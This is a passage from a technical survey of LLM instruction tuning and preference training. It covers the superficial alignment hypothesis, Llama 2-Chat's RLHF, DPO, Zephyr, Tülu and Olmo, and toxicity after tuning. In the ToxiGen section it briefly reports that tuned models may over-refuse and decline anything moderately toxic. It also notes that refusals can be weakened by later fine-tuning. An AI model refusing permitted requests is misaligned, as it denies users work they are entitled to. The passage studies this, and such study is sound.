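On opening questions, URIAL scored higher than tuning only for Llama 2 70B and the first version of Mistral 7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used in their own tests. For the 2024 models and GPT-4, tuning scored at least a point higher. On follow-up questions, tuning scored higher for every model, often by a wide margin. Zhao and colleagues suspected that this was because URIAL's examples contain no follow-ups. When they added three two-turn conversations to the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to between 6.4 and 6.7, still about a point below the tuned version's.

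Part of URIAL's success came from how the software picked tokens. Lin and colleagues always took the most likely token and penalised repetition. With these settings, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on opening questions without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL. When the software drew tokens more randomly, the base model's score fell, while the tuned model's stayed about the same. So tuning appears to make good tokens much more probable even where they already ranked first, which a count of ranks doesn't measure.

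The comparison with developers' own tuned versions is uneven because companies tune on far more than three examples. Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting and tuning on the same examples from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 requests with answers generated by a strong model. On opening questions, the two methods performed about equally well for Mistral 7B v0.2 with up to 50 examples. For Llama 3.1 8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and tuning needed at least 2,000 to match prompting's best result. Prompting stopped improving after 10 to 30 examples, but tuning kept improving with more.

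SkillMix contains no follow-up questions, but tuning on it improved the models' scores on them. Putting more SkillMix examples in the prompt lowered those scores, eventually below those of the base model with no examples. The effects of tuning evidently carried over to longer conversations better than the effects of examples in the prompt.

To find out what a base model takes from the examples, Zhao and colleagues altered them. The table gives scores on opening questions.

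| Contents of the prompt | Mistral 7B v0.2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Three questions with correct answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |
| The answers without the questions | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| The questions without the answers | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Questions with answers to others of the same kind | 6.24 | 6.26 |
| Questions with answers to others of a different kind | 4.13 | 3.73 |

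Answers alone worked almost as well as complete examples, so the models seem to have learned mostly what an assistant's answer looks like. But content also had some effect, because wrong answers in a suitable style did no better than no examples.

### Whether the base model sets a limit

Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, studied a related question using academic tasks, where scores don't depend on a judge's taste. They produced 90 tuned models by training Llama 2 7B and 13B and Mistral 7B on tasks from FLAN. They then tested whether a tuned model does well without examples on the same tasks where its base model does well with examples in the prompt.

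The two sets of scores were significantly correlated, and the tasks in the tuning data also had an effect. Bigoulaeva and colleagues concluded that pretraining limits what both base and tuned models can solve. This supports the claim about ability, if ability means what a model can do with a suitable prompt.

A correlation is fairly weak evidence for a limit, though. Some tasks are harder than others for almost any model, so the scores would be correlated even if tuning had added 20 points to every task. The researchers compared correlations instead of scores because the tuned models had trained on far more data than fits in a prompt. That was sensible, but it means their main result can't show how much tuning added.

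### Scores that keep rising with more data

The most direct challenge to the hypothesis came from Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. If tuning only teaches format, they reasoned, scores should stop improving after a small number of examples. They tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 or so examples for each of several tasks, and tested them without examples in the prompt. Scores kept rising, and the researchers fitted them with a power law:

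$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

P is the score in percent, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants for each model and task. The scores in the last three columns of the table are calculated from the published constants for GSM8K.

| Base model | a | b | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 7,500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.21 | 5.47 | 10 | 15 | 22 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.14 | 4.97 | 21 | 33 | 49 |
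| Llama 3 8B | 19.47 | 7.66 | 36 | 48 | 62 |

For Llama 2 7B, ten times as many examples raised the score by about half. The formula implies diminishing returns, and the curve for Llama 3 8B reaches 36 percent after the first 100 examples but rises only 26 more points over the next 7,400. The gain was much smaller in programming, where ten times as many examples raised Llama 3 8B's score by about 10 percent. The formula can only describe the range Raghavendra and colleagues tested, since it would eventually predict scores above 100 percent.

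To see what improved, the researchers had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers of Llama 3 models by type of error. Most formatting errors disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, while reasoning and arithmetic errors continued to fall. Total errors followed reasoning errors (r² of 0.98 in mathematics) more closely than formatting errors (0.93). The continued fall in reasoning errors is better evidence than this difference, which means little because each r² value for the 8B model rests on only four amounts of training data.

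Raghavendra and colleagues also tuned Llama 3 8B on either LIMA's thousand examples or a thousand from GSM8K. The LIMA model solved 14.7 percent of GSM8K's test problems and the GSM8K model 46.5 percent. GPT-4o still preferred the LIMA model's answer in 84.4 percent of comparisons and the GSM8K model's in 0.24 percent, so it preferred a wrong answer more than two thirds of the time. On questions that require combining two facts, the specialised model won on both accuracy and GPT-4o's preferences, so GPT-4o did not always favour LIMA's style.

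These results refute the idea that a small dataset is enough for any task, but they are less decisive about whether tuning adds ability. *Infinity Instruct* reports 50.1 percent on GSM8K for the untuned Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the model in this experiment. The model tuned on 1,000 problems may therefore have learned little more than how to use skills it already had. The further rise to about 62 percent is harder to explain this way, although practice could still have made those skills more reliable.

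### Whether tuning can add facts

Raghavendra and colleagues tested the claim about knowledge with questions on 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's training text ends. For each event, they wrote a direct question, such as which artist had 2023's most streamed song on Spotify, and a two-step question, such as who that artist's father is. They tested the base model and a version tuned on other two-step questions, before and after giving them the news. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

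| Model and question | No news | Tuned on the news | News in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, direct | 8 | 65 | 49 |
| Base model, two-step | 12 | 37 | 34 |
| Tuned for reasoning, direct | 32 | 81 | 86 |
| Tuned for reasoning, two-step | 27 | 55 | 71 |

Tuning clearly added facts. The direct questions test mostly memory because they were themselves the training examples. The two-step questions are a fairer test, and the base model gained 25 points on them. This shows that tuning can teach facts if the data contains new ones. It doesn't show that ordinary instruction tuning does so, and the hypothesis is only that a model learns "almost" all its knowledge in pretraining.

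The researchers also concluded that tuning a model for reasoning first helps it learn new knowledge. Their scores support this mainly when the news was in the prompt. In that case, the reasoning-tuned model gained 44 points on two-step questions and the base model gained 22. When they tuned both models on the news instead, the gains were nearly equal (28 and 25 points), and the reasoning-tuned model stayed ahead mostly because it had started with a higher score.

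### Measuring the hypothesis by program length

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, blamed much of the dispute on terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities" that nobody had defined. They proposed a quantity to replace them. Take a task T, such as solving school mathematics problems, and a target score δ. The conditional task complexity is the length of the shortest computer program P that reaches this score when it can use the model's weights, θ:

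$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The program's length is measured in bits. Without the model, the program would presumably have to be very long, because it would need its own means of understanding English and planning a solution. The hypothesis is that, for many complex tasks, a short program is enough if it can use a pretrained model. There is no fixed threshold for a short program or a good enough score, so the researchers plotted the trade-off between length and score.

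No general method can compute the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many programs and recorded the shortest for each score, which gives an upper bound on that length. Each program was a Python script and the data it needed. Some scripts put examples in the prompt, some tuned the model on a set of examples, and some added LoRA weights. Standard software libraries did not count towards the length.

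To keep the programs short, the researchers compressed the examples with the model itself. A token to which the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 take 1, 2 and 0.32 bits, or 3.32 in total. Text that the model already predicts well therefore adds little to the length. This total is the same sum as the loss in instruction tuning, expressed in different units.

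The programs were short. On GSM8K, the pretrained models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent without help. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) brought Olmo 3 32B, an open model from 2025, to 72.2 percent. Most of those bytes were the Python script. A 151-kilobyte program raised the score to 78.4 percent, and much longer programs barely improved on that.

Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, tuning on selected examples among medium-length ones, and LoRA weights among the longest. URIAL, LIMA and LoRA can thus all count as evidence that a pretrained model needs little additional information to do a task well.

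The new definition fits Raghavendra and colleagues' results, since reaching a low target score may take very little information and reaching a higher one far more. Vergara-Browne and colleagues were more critical of using the output layer to define superficial knowledge. When they trained only this layer of Olmo 3 7B, they got a long program and a low score. An output layer can be large. The one in Llama 2 7B has 131 million weights, which take up 262 megabytes at 16 bits each.

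They then compared pretrained models with post-trained ones, which had completed all their later tuning. Pretrained Olmo 3 7B reached its best GSM8K score, 67.6 percent, with a program of about 625 kilobytes. SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, needed about 6 gigabytes to reach its best score, as much as a complete new set of weights. For the post-trained models, programs longer than about 1 kilobyte made little difference. This suggests that post-training mostly adds information to the weights so that a user doesn't have to supply it.

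Developers had included training data from both GSM8K and IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, when they post-trained these models. This may explain part of the effect. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best GSM8K score from 58.4 to 82.8 percent. No program that started from the pretrained model reached 82.8, so the experiment gives no evidence that the final 24 points are superficial.

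Program length is also an imperfect measure of how much a model has to learn, because it ignores running time. A short script could have a model practise for months on problems it generates itself. This training would count as superficial under this definition, though most people would say the model had acquired a new ability. The 2026 study therefore supports the claim that adaptation needs little information, but it doesn't show how much adaptation changes a model.

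### Base models that have already seen instructions

All these comparisons assume that a base model has had no training as an assistant, which is not true of some newer models. According to *From Geometry to Behavior* (Xu, 2026), Alibaba mixed instruction data into Qwen 2.5's pretraining, while Google kept it out of Gemma 2's.

Xu studied one element of style, explaining things by analogy, in seven pairs of base and tuned models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. For each model, he averaged its internal vectors over prompts for an analogy and subtracted their average over prompts for a technical explanation. Adding this difference to the model's internal state while it answers a plain question should make analogies more likely.

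Xu could extract such a vector from every base model, which fits the idea that models learn styles in pretraining. But adding it hardly changed the answers of the Gemma 2 base models, although it worked in the tuned versions. The Qwen 2.5 base models responded to some extent. Their vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as those of the tuned versions, with a cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.97 (1 would mean the same direction), compared with 0.37 to 0.66 for Gemma 2.

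Xu attributed the contrast to how much instruction data each model was trained on. The cause is uncertain, because the model families differ in many other ways and he did not train two versions of one model with and without such data. If he is right, comparing a newer model with its base version may understate the effect of instruction data, because the base model was already trained on some of it.

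## Training on preferences in Llama 2-Chat and later open recipes

In 2023 Meta spent several months training Llama 2-Chat with more than a million human comparisons. By the end of that year, smaller teams could tune a chat model in a few hours, using GPT-4's ratings instead of human ones and DPO instead of reinforcement learning.

### Supervised examples and human comparisons

Touvron and colleagues at Meta started with public instruction data but found that much of it lacked the variety and quality needed for dialogue. They got better results when they set aside millions of these examples and used a small set written by paid annotators. They stopped collecting at 27,540 examples and trained on them for two epochs, excluding the prompt tokens from the loss, as is standard.

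The team then compared 180 of the annotators' answers with the tuned model's answers and found that the model's were often about as good. They therefore shifted the annotators' effort from writing answers to comparing them. They argued that annotators differ in how well they write and that a supervised model learns from both their weak answers and their good ones. People can also recognise an answer that is better than any they could have written.

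For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read responses from two versions of the model, chose one and rated how much better it was on a four-step scale. Meta collected helpfulness and safety comparisons separately, under different guidelines. The 14 weekly batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356, for a total of 1,418,091. Meta kept collecting because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy when the chat model's answers no longer resemble those the reward model was trained on. As the chat models improved, annotators more often found the two responses almost equally good.

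### Two reward models

A reward model is a copy of the chat model with a new output layer, which returns a single score r instead of probabilities for the next token. For a prompt x with a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, Meta's loss was

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - m\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and m is a margin that depends on the annotator's rating. In one version, m was 3 if the chosen response was "significantly better" and 0 if the two were nearly equal. Suppose the chosen response scores one point higher than the other. The loss is 0.31 without a margin and 2.13 with a margin of 3, so with the margin, training pushes the two scores further apart. This had only a small effect, raising average accuracy on helpfulness from 62.5 to 62.9 percent.

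Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety because the two goals can conflict, as when a user asks for instructions for making a bomb. The table gives the percentage of held-out comparisons in which each reward model scored the annotator's chosen response higher.

| Annotator's rating | Helpfulness model on helpfulness data | Safety model on safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7 | 94.3 |
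| Better | 67.5 | 76.3 |
| Slightly better | 60.9 | 65.7 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7 | 55.3 |
| All comparisons | 63.2 | 64.5 |

The reward models did well on clear differences but little better than chance on near ties, where human annotators also agreed less. GPT-4 scored 58.6 percent on the helpfulness data and 58.1 percent on the safety data, where guessing would give 50 percent. Meta's reward models had an advantage over GPT-4 because Meta had trained them on choices made under the same guidelines.

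### Rejection sampling and PPO

Meta used the reward models to train five successive versions of the chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Up to V4, it used only rejection sampling, in which the latest version of the chat model wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and Meta fine-tuned the chat model on the highest-scoring answer. Only the 70B model generated these answers. The smaller chat models were trained on them too, so they partly imitate the 70B model.

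At first, Meta trained each version of Llama 2-Chat only on answers from the version before it. As a result, V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data. Touvron and colleagues report that this solved the problem and considerably improved performance.

After V4, Meta added PPO, starting from the model that rejection sampling had produced. Rejection sampling generates a whole dataset before training on it, while PPO updates the model continually and draws new answers from the updated model. It looks for weights θ that maximise

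$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's answers. The KL term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference model, usually the one PPO started from, and β sets the strength of this penalty. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards odd answers that the reward model overrates. Meta set β to 0.01 for the 7B and 13B models and 0.005 for the larger ones. The reward was the safety score if the prompt was marked as risky or the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Training took 200 to 400 steps. Each step took about 330 seconds for the 70B model, or about 18 to 37 hours in total.

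### Keeping an instruction over many turns

Early versions of Llama 2-Chat forgot standing instructions, such as a request to act as a public figure, after a few turns. Meta addressed this with Ghost Attention, a method that changes the training data, not the model's attention layers. Meta attached an instruction to every user message and had the latest chat model reply. It then deleted the instruction from all messages except the first and trained the model on the result, counting only the last reply in the loss. The model learned to reply as if the user had repeated the instruction each time.

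Human evaluators asked the model about hobbies or identities that the first message had assigned to it. Without Ghost Attention, it answered correctly 100 percent of the time at turn 2, 10 percent at turn 4 and never at turn 6. With Ghost Attention, it still answered correctly 100 percent of the time at turn 20. The training instructions had also been about hobbies and public figures, so this result is weak evidence about other kinds of instruction, though the team shows examples of the model following instructions that were not in its training, such as always answering with a haiku.

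### Meta's ratings and outside tests

Meta tracked progress by comparing each version with ChatGPT on 584 prompts for helpfulness and 1,586 for safety. According to Meta's own reward models, Llama 2-Chat won more than half the comparisons on both after V3. These reward models had also guided the training, so they could have favoured Llama 2-Chat. With GPT-4 as the judge, its lead was smaller, but the final version still won more than 60 percent.

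Human raters saw less of a difference: on about 4,000 prompts, they preferred Llama 2-Chat 70B to ChatGPT in 36 percent of cases, rated the two equal in 31.5 percent, and preferred ChatGPT in the rest. The prompts included no programming or reasoning problems, which Touvron and colleagues list as a limitation of the evaluation.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI tested Llama 2-Chat on maths and coding problems in *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023). The 70B model scored 59.0 on GSM8K and 52.1 on HumanEval, while the version of ChatGPT that Meta had used in its own comparison scored 76.0 and 88.4. On AlpacaEval, however, Llama 2-Chat scored 94.5 and ChatGPT 83.6.

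The same tests can be used to compare Llama 2-Chat with its base model. In each pair, the first number is for the base model and the second is for the chat model.

| Size | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | TyDiQA | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 41.8 / 46.8 | 12.0 / 12.0 | 39.3 / 25.6 | 51.2 / 22.7 | 26.8 / 24.0 |
| 13B | 52.0 / 53.2 | 25.0 / 9.0 | 48.9 / 40.3 | 56.5 / 32.1 | 32.5 / 33.1 |
| 70B | 64.5 / 60.9 | 55.5 / 59.0 | 66.0 / 49.0 | 62.6 / 44.4 | 60.1 / 52.1 |

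Meta's tuning lowered the BBH and TyDiQA scores at every size. The losses could come from either supervised or preference training, and some may be due to the test format. The 13B chat model's GSM8K score of 9.0 is especially doubtful because Chen and colleagues, in their study of superficial knowledge, measured 32.4 for the same model, far above the base model.

### Direct preference optimization

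PPO requires a reward model and a steady supply of newly generated answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can pursue the same objective without either. Their derivation begins with the model that would maximise PPO's objective for a given reward r:

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

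This model raises the reference model's probability for answers with a high reward. Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is impractical, but the equation can be solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The reward model's loss, without Meta's margin, depends only on the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same Z(x), so it cancels. Putting the model in training, $p_\theta$, in place of $p^*$ gives the DPO loss:

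$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference model, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. Suppose that after some training the first logarithm is +2 and the second is −3. The model now gives the chosen response about 7.4 times as much probability as the reference model does, and the rejected response about a twentieth as much. With β = 0.1, the margin between them is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, and the loss is −log σ(0.5) = −log 0.622, or 0.474.

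The size of each update is also proportional to σ of the negative margin, which is 0.5 at the start and 0.378 in this example, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly have less influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate. The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so values of −1 and −6 would also give 0.474, although the model would then have made both responses less likely.

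In their own experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as PPO. However, PPO trains on the current model's answers, while DPO normally uses a fixed set, which may have come from other models.

### Zephyr and Mistral 7B Instruct

In October 2023, Hugging Face released Zephyr, the best-known early model trained with DPO (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023). The team tuned it from Mistral 7B without collecting any human ratings. They started with UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million dialogues written by ChatGPT. A model tuned on all of it made capitalisation errors and opened answers with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car, so the team filtered the set to about 200,000 dialogues and trained on those.

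The preference stage used UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts with four responses each, written by various models and rated by GPT-4. The response with the highest average rating was labelled as chosen, and one of the other three was picked at random as the rejected response. Training runs took two to four hours on 16 A100 processors.

To measure the contribution of each stage, Tunstall and colleagues trained four versions of Mistral 7B:

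| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8 |
| Supervised tuning on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.7 |
| The same, then supervised tuning on the chosen responses | 6.19 | 78.5 |
| Supervised tuning on UltraChat, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1 |

When trained with DPO but no supervised tuning, the model did not learn the chat template and kept printing its markers after the answer. Further supervised training on the chosen responses lowered scores on both MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, so the benefit of DPO seems to come from the contrast with rejected responses and not just from seeing more good ones. The paper describes the full recipe as giving a large increase on both tests, but on AlpacaEval DPO added only 0.4 points to supervised tuning, well within the margin of error of about 1.2. The released model trained on the preferences for three epochs instead of one and scored 7.34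 on MT-Bench and 90.6 on AlpacaEval.

Mistral AI's own Instruct model has the same base model as Zephyr but only supervised tuning. It scored 6.84 on MT-Bench, slightly above Zephyr's supervised stage and half a point below the final Zephyr. Llama 2-Chat 70B scored 6.86, almost the same as the Instruct model, which has a tenth of the parameters and no preference training. Zephyr scored 61.4 on MMLU and the Instruct model 55.4, but their supervised data differed, so DPO may not be the cause of the gap.

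Ivison and colleagues, one of whom had worked on Zephyr, also tested it. Their MT-Bench score, 7.35, almost matched Hugging Face's, but their AlpacaEval score, 86.3, was lower. Zephyr had beaten Llama 2-Chat 70B on MT-Bench, but it scored 28.0 on GSM8K, a mathematics test, compared with 59.0 for Llama 2-Chat 70B. Li and colleagues later measured 48.1 for the untuned Mistral 7B, so tuning may have made Zephyr worse at mathematics, but the two tests may have used different prompts. Hugging Face's team acknowledged weaknesses in mathematics and programming and warned that GPT-4 gives higher scores to long answers and to models trained on its own output. Zephyr's answers on AlpacaEval averaged 2,721 characters, compared with 838 for the March 2023 version of ChatGPT.

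### Tülu 2 before and after DPO

Tülu 2, the Allen Institute's family of tuned Llama 2 models, gives clearer evidence about the effect of DPO because Ivison and colleagues tested each model before and after applying it. They first tuned Llama 2 on 326,154 examples, including worked reasoning, ShareGPT conversations and LIMA's data, then applied DPO using Zephyr's recipe and preference data.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
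|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 73.9 / 85.1 | 78.9 / 89.5 | 86.6 / 95.1 |
| MT-Bench | 6.30 / 6.27 | 6.70 / 7.00 | 7.49 / 7.89 |
| Answer length on AlpacaEval (characters) | 1,248 / 1,437 | 1,034 / 1,414 | 1,011 / 1,414 |
| MMLU | 50.4 / 50.7 | 55.4 / 55.3 | 67.3 / 67.8 |
| GSM8K | 34.0 / 34.5 | 46.0 / 49.5 | 73.0 / 71.5 |
| BBH | 48.5 / 45.5 | 49.5 / 49.4 | 68.4 / 66.0 |
| TyDiQA | 46.4 / 44.5 | 53.2 / 39.7 | 53.6 / 35.8 |

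DPO raised AlpacaEval scores at every size and hardly changed factual knowledge, as measured by MMLU. The changes on GSM8K were small and went in both directions, so they are probably noise. Answers became 15 percent longer at 7B and about 40 percent longer at 70B, which must account for part of the rise on AlpacaEval, because GPT-4 tends to rate longer answers higher. At 7B, the MT-Bench score did not rise, even though GPT-4 judges both tests.

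The largest loss was on TyDiQA. Ivison and colleagues suggested that training on mostly English data had made answers in other languages less natural for the model, but they did not test this by adding data in other languages. The longer answers may also have lowered the score, as may have happened after tuning on ShareGPT.

The team had also tried to save memory in the supervised stage with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that compresses the frozen weights. In the 7B model, this reduced scores from 73.9 to 56.1 on AlpacaEval and from 34.0 to 20.5 on GSM8K. The gap narrowed in larger models, but the team decided not to use QLoRA for DPO.

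### DPO and PPO on the same data

Llama 2-Chat and Zephyr differ in far more than the choice between PPO and DPO. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of that choice by training the same supervised model, Tülu 2 13B, with each method on the same preference data. They tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks in six categories. The table gives the PPO model's score minus the DPO model's.

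| Preference data | Reasoning | Programming | Truthfulness | Safety | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange votes | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's human comparisons) | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| Nectar (model-made comparisons) | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.2 |

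PPO had the higher average with all five datasets, but its mean advantage was only 0.7 points. Some of the category differences come mostly from one dataset. For example, Chatbot Arena accounts for almost all of PPO's average gain of 2.3 points in safety. Models trained with PPO were much more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems, which may explain their better results in reasoning.

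The choice of data made a larger difference. The team used DPO to compare 14 preference datasets. The supervised model averaged 56.8, and the preference-tuned models ranged from 51.5 with Chatbot Arena's 2024 data to 61.0 with UltraFeedback. Factual knowledge scores stayed within about a point of each other, in line with the earlier Tülu 2 results. Model-made preferences generally worked better than human ones, although the comparison did not include Meta's large collection. The best results came from data with separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. HelpSteer, which has 9,270 human comparisons of this kind, did about as well as HH-RLHF, which has 158,530 comparisons.

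GPT-4 produced the ratings in UltraFeedback and also judges the responses in AlpacaEval, so part of the gain in following instructions may reflect GPT-4's preferences. The original version of UltraFeedback also contained prompts from TruthfulQA, as the Tülu 2 team had found in 2023. That overlap can't explain all the gains in truthfulness, since the full StackExchange dataset raised the score almost as much.

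Touvron and colleagues had expected any improvement in a reward model to improve the chat model directly, other things being equal. The 2024 experiments support this only in part. Replacing a 13B reward model trained on UltraFeedback with a 70B one trained on the same data raised the PPO model's GSM8K score from 53.0 to 58.0, but raised its overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8. A 13B reward model trained on a mixture of datasets scored highest on RewardBench, a direct test of reward models, at 79.8, but the PPO model trained with it had the lowest average of the four, 61.6.

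The 2024 paper recommended PPO with a large reward model and model-generated preferences for the best overall performance. It also noted that DPO takes less computing power and engineering work, which may matter more to a small team than a 0.7-point difference.

### Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3

*Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute's next recipe, kept DPO. It tunes Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters in three stages: supervised tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The supervised data combines a general mixture with specialised sets for mathematics, Python programming and instructions with precise requirements. The three stages do not include rejection sampling or Meta's pair of reward models.

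In RLVR, a program checks the answer instead of a reward model estimating how much a person would like it. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the model's final number with the known answer and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the request is for exactly three bullet points, the program counts them. A confident tone or a longer explanation does not increase the reward, but a solution with faulty reasoning can still receive it if the final number is right. No program can check advice or a short story in this way, which is a reason to keep a training stage based on preferences.

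The change also fits the 2024 comparison, in which a larger reward model helped mainly with mathematics. A program can check the answers to mathematics problems without a reward model to estimate their quality.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) applies the same three stages to the institute's own base models, for which it also released the pretraining data. Its developers reported that the tuned models were competitive with open-weight models of similar size and some OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo. *Olmo 3* (2025) splits the recipe into two lines that start from the same base model. The Think models write out long reasoning before they answer, and the Instruct models are meant for ordinary conversation. The developers called the 32-billion-parameter Think model the strongest fully open reasoning model and said it narrowed the gap to Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B after training on a sixth as many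 tokens. Both papers' performance claims come from the developers' own evaluations.

A third line, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning to the Olmo 3 base model with no supervised tuning. It is a research model for studying how the pretraining data affects reinforcement learning. In Zephyr's earlier ablation, a model trained with DPO but no supervised stage could not use its chat template.

Meta released only the base and final versions of Llama 2, so outside researchers could not measure how much each training stage contributed. The Allen Institute publishes a checkpoint of its OLMo models after every stage, which other teams now use. *Represented but misread* (2026), for example, follows changes inside OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 from one stage to the next. It does the same for Apertus 1.5, another fully open model, whose developers applied reinforcement learning before DPO.

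## Safety tuning, refusals and what later fine-tuning does to them

Some open-weight models became much safer without any deliberate safety tuning, because the people or models that wrote their instruction data had declined some requests. Meta and others later deliberately trained their models to refuse. Either way, a model could also refuse harmless requests, and later fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken its refusals of harmful ones.

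### Toxic output after ordinary instruction tuning

Wang and colleagues tested their tuned LLaMA models on ToxiGen, with 500 hateful prompts for each group of people. The table shows the percentage of outputs that a classifier labelled toxic.

| Tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 | 82.6 |
| Code-Alpaca | 84.3 | 92.0 |
| Self-Instruct | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| Dolly | 72.1 | 78.9 |
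| SuperNI | 85.3 | 77.3 |
| Flan V2 | 77.5 | 61.4 |
| Alpaca | 63.2 | 58.1 |
| Unnatural Instructions | 35.8 | 55.7 |
| CoT | 63.0 | 43.9 |
| Baize | 77.2 | 41.2 |
| OpenAssistant | 39.2 | 5.2 |
| ShareGPT | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| Human mixture | 51.8 | 76.9 |
| Human+GPT mixture | 10.6 | 0.1 |

Tuning on GPT4-Alpaca cut the share of prompts for which the 13B model produced toxic text from 82.6 to 1.2 percent, while tuning on Code-Alpaca raised it to 92.0 percent. Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca contain the same requests, so the gap between their results, 58.1 and 1.2 percent, must come from the answers. Answers from OpenAI's chat models did not always help this much. ChatGPT generated both sides of the conversations in Baize, and the 13B model tuned on them still produced toxic text for 41.2 percent of the prompts. These conversations probably contain few hostile questions and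 therefore few refusals.

Mixing in other data can also dilute the effect. Tuning on OpenAssistant's data alone brought the 13B model's rate down to 5.2 percent. The model tuned on the human mixture, where OpenAssistant makes up only about a seventh of the examples, had a rate of 76.9 percent.

The 13B models tuned on GPT4-Alpaca and ShareGPT produced less toxic text than the models they imitated. On the same ToxiGen prompts, ChatGPT produced toxic text 27.7 percent of the time and GPT-4 10.6 percent. Wang and colleagues suggested that the tuned models had overfitted to refusing and declined anything moderately toxic, while OpenAI's models were more balanced. ToxiGen can't confirm this, because it counts both refusals and friendly completions as non-toxic. A better test would check whether the tuned models also refused harmless requests that mentioned the same groups.

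The comparison with untuned LLaMA is less exact than the comparisons among tuned models. Wang and colleagues gave the base model the raw prompt and stopped it at the first line break, but put the prompt into a chat template for the tuned models and asked them to complete it. This difference in prompting could account for some of the smaller changes, such as the one after tuning on SuperNI.

Touvron and colleagues also used ToxiGen. Llama 2 70B's rate of toxic output fell from 24.6 percent before tuning to 0.01 percent in the chat version, and no size of Llama 2-Chat exceeded 0.02 percent. ChatGPT's rate was 0.2 percent, and the 7B Instruct versions of Falcon and MPT scored 7.9 and 16.3 percent. These figures are not comparable with those in the table, because the two teams used different sets of prompts.

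### Refusals inherited from the training data

Gudibande and colleagues saw a similar drop in toxicity in the LLaMA models they trained to imitate ChatGPT. They measured it with RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings for the model to complete. The more imitation data they used, the less toxic the completions were. They attributed this to the model learning to abstain as ChatGPT does, and concluded that a team with a strong base model could use imitation to avoid paying for its own safety data.

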